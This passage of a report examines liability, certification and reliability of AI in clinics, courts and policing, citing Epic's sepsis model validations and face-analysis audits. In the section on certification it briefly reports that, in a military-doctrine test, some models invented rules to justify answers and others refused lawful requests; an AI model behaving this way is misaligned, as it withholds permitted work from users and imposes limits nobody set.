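These gaps matter for assigning responsibility. The map can help a regulator see that many companies depend on one developer, whose mistakes could reach all of their customers. It is much less likely to include a private contract such as the one between the example clinic and the small software company that built its triage tool. A patient's lawyer would need to get that contract from the clinic or the company. A rule requiring vendors to disclose their own suppliers to each customer would probably help such a patient more than a better search of public documents.

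### When everyone can blame someone else

Critics of divided responsibility worry that it will leave nobody answerable. If the clinic alone is responsible, the patient at least knows whom to sue. If responsibility depends on what each party could have known and changed, the developer can blame the clinic's alert threshold, the clinic can blame the vendor's instructions, and the vendor can blame the developer's model. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault" and that their contracts may already have shifted the liability. Patients could also struggle to get information about how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm.

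One answer is to compensate the patient first and divide the bill afterwards. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which can then claim the others' shares. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 60% at fault, the vendor 30% and the clinic 10%. The patient collects $1 million from the clinic, which then seeks $600,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the developer and the clinic must cover its share, and the patient loses nothing. This protects the patient but weakens the link between responsibility and control, since a clinic that was 10% at fault may end up paying much more than 10%. The AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would make that less likely.

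Another option is to name in advance the party that must answer first. Reed and his co-authors would name the regulated firm. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that a party may be accountable without having directly caused the harm, because it has the money to pay, can explain what happened, or holds a senior position in the organisation. The clinic would answer first to the patient, and the developer would still have to answer to the clinic.

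These arrangements help patients get paid more than they help them prove fault, and a patient who can't show that anyone was at fault will still collect nothing. A legislature could respond by requiring each company to keep records of its tests and changes, and by letting a court presume that a company with no records was at fault. Companies would then have a reason to look for faults in their own components. Without a rule like this, a company judged by what it knew would benefit from not finding out. Supporters of this view therefore need to ask what the company *could* have known.

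### The effect on open-weight models

Holding developers liable for the tools hospitals build on their models might also discourage open-weight releases. A developer that charges for an API can raise its prices to cover claims, but one that gives a model away earns nothing from downloads and often doesn't know who is using it. Without such releases, clinics would lose the option of running a fixed version of a model on their own machines.

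The MedGemma terms described earlier suggest that this concern is realistic, since Google evidently wants to offer the model without taking on a device manufacturer's duties. The terms don't show how Google would respond to a narrower duty, such as publishing the faults it knows about.

This view would usually give a developer a narrower duty once it has released a model's weights, because it can no longer change the copies. The developer would be responsible for what it could have done before release, including testing the model and warning users about known weaknesses. A software company that later fine-tuned the model on its own data would be responsible for the effects of that training. If the developer discovered a serious fault after release, it would have to announce the fault but could not be blamed if a clinic kept using the old version.

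However, if responsibility follows control, a company could try to avoid it by releasing a risky model openly and then saying that it no longer had any control. Defenders of the view can reply that the company controlled the decision to release the model. Whether that decision was reasonable depends on what the company could have foreseen. A company can more easily foresee that hospitals will use a model trained on medical images than that a clinic will use a general-purpose chatbot for triage. A developer of medical models would therefore bear more responsibility, even though it may have done more than other developers to make its model suitable for medicine.

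## The view that high-stakes decisions need models built and certified for the purpose

Some researchers argue that a general-purpose model is the wrong starting point for high-stakes decisions. They want hospitals, courts and police forces to use models built for one task, and preferably certified for it by an independent body. The two previous views, by contrast, accept the use of a pre-trained model and concern who should test it and be responsible for it.

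### Why a claim of reliability needs a defined purpose

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) set three conditions for calling a machine learning model reliable. Someone must define the cases it will face, precisely enough to draw a random sample of them. Someone must set a minimum performance based on the risks. The model must then reach that minimum on a random sample that had no influence on its development. They compare an untested model to a knife that cuts apples, broccoli and watermelons but squashes a bent cucumber. Nobody can say how often the knife fails without knowing what people will cut with it and in what kind of kitchen.

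A model likewise has no single error rate. If inputs of type *i* make up a share *wᵢ* of all cases, and the model gets a fraction *eᵢ* of them wrong, its overall error rate is

*R* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

Suppose a triage model mislabels 1% of messages in English and 20% of messages that mix English and Portuguese. At a clinic where 5% of messages are mixed, it mislabels about 2% overall. At a clinic where 60% are mixed, it mislabels more than 12%.

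Nobody has listed the types of input a general-purpose model will receive, and its developer can't measure error rates for every job that customers give it. The developer also can't know how common each type of input will be, which in a clinic depends on the patients. Advocates of purpose-built models conclude that no finite test of a model alone can certify it for a given use, however capable it is.

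Safety engineers have long certified systems for specific uses. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that there is no test for a "generic" vehicle. A safety case, the document that often supports such an approval, is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI companies for applying the term to models in general. They write about military AI, and see no reason to think that a model's score on generic puzzles predicts how well it would identify targets. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, offers some support. Some models invented rules to justify their answers and others refused lawful requests, problems that civilian safety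 tests alone would not capture.

With a defined purpose, testers can also work out how much testing is enough. Engineers express the required reliability of safety systems in levels. In Khlaaf and Myers West's table, a system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest only 0.001% to 0.01%. If a triage tool misses a fraction *p* of urgent messages, the chance that it misses none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs 29 urgent messages without a miss to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 10%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

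### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants high-stakes models to be simple enough for people to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which Rudin suspects many judges don't know. If judges used the three rules instead, they could see immediately that seriousness isn't considered.

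Companies often try to explain a complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. Rudin argues that if the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten. If they always agreed, a court could discard the complex model and use the simple one.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data.

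Rudin's argument is strongest for lending and bail, where the data usually come in tables. A three-rule model can't interpret a patient's description of chest pain, although Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability even into models that process images. COMPAS was also built for a single purpose, so its faults support the case for readable models but not the case for single-purpose ones.

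### What developers of narrow models have to work out

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue for narrow models in policing. To build one, a team has to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the model's errors, which it can then break down by ethnicity or age. A police force that uses a general-purpose model can skip these steps and write a prompt.

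Police forces may find it hard to measure the accuracy of a model's summaries. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving out one fact, even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks argue that most open-ended text of this kind has no agreed standard of correctness, so nobody can reduce its accuracy to a single number. They recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and that they pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and findings for specific policing tasks. Relins and Birks consider that condition achievable.

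Policy analyst Vincent Carchidi extends the argument to all uses in which a failure could cause physical harm. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), he says systems for these uses need to be both accurate and consistent, giving the same output whenever they receive the same input. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that generative AI fails on both counts and should have no influence over weapons. *Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes her as saying generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Carchidi proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules.

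### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models are more accurate than those Cummings wrote about in 2025, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 questions and three variants of each, making 544. The variants changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

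The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four versions of a question four times. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
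| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The scoring is strict. If a model answers one version correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *a*. Six correct answers give 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third. The score for a group of four versions is the product of their four results. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore scores 96% on single tries and 33% on the stricter measure.

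The single-try figure is the better estimate of how many mistakes a model will make in total, but a deployer should care about the stricter figure because it shows how well one correct answer predicts correct answers in similar cases. Suppose the triage tool correctly flags "my chest has felt tight since lunch" in a test. The clinic would like to assume that the tool will flag the same message tomorrow, and also "tightness in my chest after eating". The exam results suggest that this assumption is risky. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake on a group of questions, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time.

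Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A clinic can find the consistent mistakes by running each test message once, but it has to run the messages repeatedly to find the others.

These percentages are not error rates for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it at least once, and they favoured questions on which a failure would seem absurd. However, most of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the exam isn't simply a list of those models' known mistakes.

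The exam also does not show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models, and nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason longer raised its score on the stricter measure from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. A hospital should therefore not assume that more reasoning will correct a general-purpose model's mistakes on scans, though how well a model reads everyday pictures is a poor guide to how well it reads scans.

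### What certification would involve

The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz have published a certification scheme for machine learning. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describe a catalogue of about 200 requirements. The vendor of a purpose-built model would have to do the following, among other things:

- Define the task and the minimum performance, and show that software without machine learning could not do the job well enough.
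- Document where the data came from, including any data used in pre-training, and show that they represent the cases the model will face.
- Test the model on data that nobody used during development, then run a field test with entirely new data under safe but realistic conditions.
- Keep the model unchanged and make sure that incoming data stay similar to the data it was tested on.

Auditors read the documentation, interview staff and inspect test records. A certificate lasts three years, with another audit every year or after a major change. Even a small update to the model requires recertification, though this usually takes less work than the original audit.

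The catalogue sorts applications into four levels by the harm they could do. In 2021 it covered only the lower two, for applications that could cause limited, temporary injury but not death. It therefore could not have been used to certify a triage tool that might miss a heart attack, or many of the other applications for which certification matters most.

A vendor that calls a closed model through an API would also struggle to document the model's pre-training data. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who all worked on the catalogue, later argued that rules restricting how developers choose training data are futile, because only tests of the finished model can show how it behaves. If auditors relied on such tests and collected the test cases after training ended, secret training data would be less of an obstacle.

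### Whether purpose-built models are safer

Defenders of general-purpose models reply that these models now outperform many specialised ones. Suppose a certified triage model misses eight of every 100 urgent messages and a system based on a general-purpose model misses four. A clinic that insisted on the certificate would miss four more urgent messages per 100. This argument holds only if someone has tested both systems on messages like the clinic's, because a high score on a medical exam wouldn't show how many urgent messages a system misses. Often, though, there is no certified model to compare. Relins and Birks accept that a narrow tool will often be impractical because the data don't exist or development would cost too much.

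Purpose-built models also have a poor record. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems between 2012 and 2021. Some systems attempted tasks that no model could do, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly designed, broke down in use or lacked the abilities their sellers claimed. Many had a single purpose, such as Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Epic's sepsis model, discussed earlier, was also built for one task.

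Raji and colleagues mainly object that people debating fairness and explanation tend to assume that a product works. Their collection of failures supports testing every product before sale, whatever kind of model it contains, but it can't show how often narrow models fail or whether general-purpose models would have done better.

### Certifying the system instead of the model

A vendor could instead seek certification for a whole system that uses a general-purpose model for one task. The triage tool's vendor could fix the model's version and instructions, accept only messages from the clinic's form, and allow only the answers "urgent" and "routine". Auditors could then compare the tool's labels with doctors' judgements on a random sample of new messages. The system would have a defined task and population, which the model alone lacks.

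Nessler and colleagues think a chatbot's responses to typical first prompts could in principle be certified, but they warn that tests on random samples don't predict what happens when users deliberately search for a particular output. If patients learned that the words "crushing chest pain" moved them up a triage tool's queue, the tool's earlier test results would no longer apply.

Relins and Birks disagree. They want the rules to "follow the model, not the wrapper", so that any system with a general-purpose model at any step would count as general-purpose. Their argument is persuasive for a tool that summarises witness statements, because auditors would have no reliable way to count misleading omissions. It is less persuasive for the triage tool, because auditors can count missed urgent cases and compare the misses between groups of patients, whichever kind of model produced the labels.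 Whether someone can check the output against a correct answer matters more than whether the model is general-purpose.

*We have no Science of safe AI*, by the think tank CFG, draws a different conclusion from the fact that one model can operate in many high-stakes settings at once. It proposes setting safety standards according to a model's capabilities rather than its uses. Such standards could help decide which models a developer may release, but they wouldn't measure how many heart attacks a clinic's triage tool misses.

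A direct comparison would help settle the disagreement. Researchers could give the same new messages to a purpose-built model, to a fixed system based on a general-purpose model, and to nurses working without either. They should do this as external validation at several clinics, and repeat and reword some messages to measure consistency. If the general-purpose system did at least as well at every clinic, there would be little reason to reject it because of the model inside. If it failed more often on kinds of message that nobody had thought to test, Relins and Birks would have good grounds for distrusting the wrapper. Even a large trial could miss rare faults. If it included 300 urgent messages, it would have a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one in 1,000 such messages, so the clinics would have to keep counting mistakes after the trial ended.

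## Whether a model's test results hold in a new place

Few clinics could run a trial like that, so most will rely on results from somewhere else. If those results carry over, one careful test by the developer could be enough for every customer. If they don't, somebody has to test the model at each site, which strengthens the case for giving the deployer that job.

### Why performance changes between sites

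Distribution shift is any difference between the cases behind a model's training and test results and the cases it receives in use. Let *x* be the model's input, such as a patient's message, and *y* the correct answer, such as "urgent". The mix of cases at one clinic is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

The first term, P(*y*), is the base rate, or how common urgent cases are. The second describes what urgent and routine cases look like. If only the base rate differs, as in the earlier triage example, a tool's positive predictive value changes but its sensitivity and specificity do not. If urgent cases also look different, sensitivity and specificity change too, and calculating the new values requires data from the new clinic.

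Cases can look different because the patients differ. An older person with a serious infection, for example, may be confused rather than feverish. Cases can also look different because staff record them differently. If nurses at one hospital enter a temperature every hour and nurses at another do so every four hours, a model that relies on rising temperatures will detect a fever later at the second. A new brand of scanner can change the brightness of every image. Data can also shift within one hospital over time. Sepsis alerts from one widely used model rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

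A model may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A program that used only the hospital, rating every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious, would have had an AUROC of 0.86. Networks could identify the hospital from the images almost perfectly. The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

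Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, plotted the records of COVID-19 patients from four groups of English hospitals so that similar records appeared close together. Some of the Oxford patients formed a separate cluster, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign of site-specific features, such as measuring devices or methods of data collection.

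Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data may not determine which pattern a model learns, a problem called underspecification. Suppose that at one hospital, fever and an order for antibiotics always appear together in patients who are developing sepsis. A model that relies on fever and a model that relies on the order will then get identical scores on any test that uses that hospital's data. At a second hospital, doctors wait for laboratory results before ordering antibiotics. The model that relies on fever still gives an early warning there, but the model that relies on the order gives none until a doctor has already acted.

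In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained several copies of a model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who picks the copy with the best test score may therefore be choosing almost at random how well the model will perform with a new camera.

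### Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how much these differences can matter. Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, converts a weighted sum of facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals installed the model.

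Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

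Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and said doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. Its statement, quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183 patients, one for every 38 stays with an alert. Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed more patients, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

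A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and Michigan measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model therefore learned to predict only the cases that clinicians had noticed, and only from when they noticed them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores from after staff had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

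Other hospitals also had disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and over 900,000 encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Even the best site's AUROC, 0.72, was below Epic's range.

The confidence interval describes the average site, which is not what a twelfth hospital needs to know. The 11 results have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.063, so a rough 95% range for one new hospital is

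0.65 ± 2.23 × 0.063 × √(1 + 1/11)

or about 0.50 to 0.79. The model could be useless there or nearly as good as Epic reported. Even this range may be too narrow, since nine of the 11 sites belonged to one network.

Across those nine sites, the model was least accurate in the hospitals with the most sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The model also performed worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who are already very ill for other reasons.

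The same threshold gave different results elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, which also used a threshold of 6. Staff received alerts in 5% of visits, compared with 18% of stays in Michigan. The model caught 15% of sepsis cases counting only alerts in the six hours before onset. It caught 41% over the whole visit, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. Houston's figures cover emergency patients and use a different definition of sepsis, so the difference from Michigan isn't purely an effect of place.

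Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, did nearly as well on average as Epic had reported, unlike some of the company's other models. Its pooled AUROC was 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital could not have relied on the average for this model either.

### Version 2 and local tuning

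Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they found each site's score threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases.

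| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had told the researchers to expect an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the vendor's figure was accurate. Version 2 also did better at every site than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. That range is higher than version 1's results in the meta-analysis, which suggests that some of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from a change in how researchers test the model.

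All four health systems had tuned version 2 before using it, so their results are evidence that Epic's design works well after local tuning. The results don't show that one fixed model works everywhere. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model would have performed without tuning.

The study may overstate the model's performance because staff were already seeing its alerts, and the definition of sepsis depends partly on whether they ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

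The other feature is that Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard such patients' scores from that hour. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, but only to 54% at Emory. How quickly a hospital's laboratory returns a blood count can therefore affect how many patients the model helps, even if the model is unchanged.

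### The base-rate calculation

Michigan's results show why a model with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of encounters with sepsis, the positive predictive value is

PPV = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

The numerator counts correct alerts, and the denominator counts all alerts. With Michigan's figures,

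PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 0.13

Out of 10,000 encounters, 410 involve sepsis and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, which is about 1,630 false alarms. Staff therefore have to check between seven and eight flagged patients, on average, to find one with sepsis.

If the model kept its Michigan sensitivity and specificity at a hospital with MetroHealth's 1.8% incidence, its positive predictive value would fall to 6%. At MetroHealth it was actually 20%, because the model's specificity there was 96% instead of 83%. A hospital that adjusted Michigan's results only for its own base rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

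### Copying a threshold from another hospital

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have missed more than the 40% of sepsis cases it missed at Michigan's own threshold of 14. The figures above don't show how many more, but the study included 1,345 sepsis cases from four months at Michigan, so each ten-point fall in sensitivity would mean about 134 more missed cases over the same period. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold, it would have caught at least as many cases as it did at 37, probably with many more false alarms.

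The two hospitals' models also have different weights after tuning, so a score of 37 does not mean the same thing at both. Even within one organisation, a single threshold may not suit everyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

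Yang and colleagues measured the effect of keeping a model's original threshold at a new hospital. They trained models to detect COVID-19 at each of four English hospital groups, set the thresholds to catch 85% of cases, and tried each model at the other three. At Portsmouth, the imported models caught an average of 67% of cases with their original thresholds and 79% with thresholds reset using Portsmouth's data. Resetting the thresholds raised the figure from 71% to 88% in Birmingham but left it at 86% in Bedfordshire.

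At Portsmouth, the copied threshold would have missed about 120 more of every 1,000 people with COVID-19 than the reset one, though the AUROC was the same with both. Resetting the threshold lower also brings more false alarms. Fine-tuning the models on local data raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89 at Portsmouth, but hardly changed the number of cases they caught. A hospital that can't retrain a model could still get much of the benefit by resetting its threshold.

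### What a small fall in AUROC can hide

Most evidence about whether models transfer consists of AUROCs, and some of it is fairly reassuring. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse, only 84 of which included external validation. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital, less than Rockenschaub and colleagues had expected from earlier research. About half the models lost more than 0.05, and about one in 18 gained more than 0.05.

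Models that nobody tested elsewhere may well perform worse, since researchers who plan an external test have a reason to build a model that will pass it. About 80% of the 84 studies used MIMIC, a public database from a single US hospital, for training, testing or both. A model that works on MIMIC and one other American database may still fail in a hospital outside the United States.

A small fall in AUROC can also have a large effect at the threshold a hospital uses. Suppose the scores of patients who will get worse and those who won't follow two bell curves of equal width. If the AUROC is 0.85 and the hospital accepts false alarms for 5% of stable patients, the model catches 43% of the patients who will get worse. If the AUROC falls by 0.037, the model catches 35%, so the hospital loses almost a fifth of its correct alerts.

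The drop in a model's performance at a new site can be larger when timing is counted, which matters because a correct alert is of little use if it arrives too late. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition in which teams built sepsis models and the organisers tested them at a new hospital. The models' AUROCs fell only mildly there, but on a score that rewarded timely predictions, the models did worse than if they had made no predictions at all.

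The AUROC can also *rise* without any improvement in the model, because it depends on which healthy patients a hospital includes in the comparison. Suppose a model ranks septic patients above other admitted patients 75% of the time, and above people who go home the same day 98% of the time. At a hospital where half the patients without sepsis go home the same day, its AUROC is

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.865

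If 80% of patients go home the same day, it is 0.934, even though the model is no better at finding sepsis among admitted patients in the second hospital.

Differences in which patients were included probably explain part of the variation in version 2's results. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters, more than two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the two systems with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, also had the shortest visits, with a median of about five hours. Results also varied with the definition of sepsis. Using three standard definitions, Dutta and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 from the same scores.

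Researchers also have to decide whether to judge a model once per patient or every time it produces a score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston without local tuning. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for initial testing. When they counted each patient once, using the highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

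The first method makes the model look more accurate because patients without sepsis tend to leave sooner, so it has less time to raise a false alarm about them. Nurses, however, receive alerts one at a time. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts to spare staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

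The per-patient result of 0.86 falls within the range that Wong and colleagues found for tuned models, so version 2 might not need much tuning to rank patients well. The comparison is weak, though, because the patients and methods differed.

### Face analysis outside medicine

Companies that sold face-analysis software over APIs had a similar problem with the people in their tests. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They tested the photographs on APIs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and checked how often each API gave the wrong gender.

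| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first row might have thought Microsoft's product worked well for everyone. Existing collections of test photographs would not have corrected that impression. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a product could score well on either while often failing on darker-skinned women.

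All three companies soon released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. We can infer little from these figures about the products on sale today. But they show that developers could correct much of the problem once someone had measured it, and that a public audit of three companies did not ensure that a fourth had corrected it too.

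The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since run a much larger test of face software. Its 2019 report on demographic effects, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, covered 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. With the same match threshold for everyone, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others. These false match rates were usually high for people from East Asia, but several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for them. The training data may be the reason, although NIST did not examine how developers had built their algorithms.

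A border agency that copied a threshold from tests on European faces could therefore have far more false matches than it expected, for much the same reason as a hospital that copied a sepsis threshold. NIST also evaluates age-estimation software, which is closer to the products in *Gender Shades*. It first reported results in 2024 and updates them as developers submit new algorithms. On one set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years for the best new algorithm. But errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and varied with image quality and the person's region of birth. A shop that used such software to check customers' ages would still need to know how well it worked with the shop's own cameras and customers.

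### Separating the effects of place and tuning

Some models perform well in new places. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke Health in another health system's emergency departments. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis research, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong, but calls such results uncommon. A hospital needs to know whether it can tell, before buying a model, if the model will perform well there.

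Existing studies of version 2 don't settle this, because nobody has reported results for tuned and untuned models on the same patients at several hospitals. Researchers could get those results by running version 2 at a random sample of the hospitals that still use version 1, in silent mode so that its alerts couldn't influence the diagnoses. They would test three forms: untuned with a threshold copied from elsewhere, untuned with a local threshold, and fully tuned. Each hospital would use the same definition of sepsis and record enough cases to measure how many each form detected, how early, and how many false alerts it raised.

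The researchers could then try to predict the model's results at each hospital from facts the hospital already knows, such as its sepsis rate, the length of its patients' stays and the speed of its laboratory. If they could predict sensitivity and false alerts to within a few percentage points at hospitals they had not yet examined, a developer could publish those predictions and most hospitals would need only a brief check. If similar hospitals still had very different results, even a large test elsewhere would be a poor substitute for a local one.

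## Whether the model behind an API stays the same

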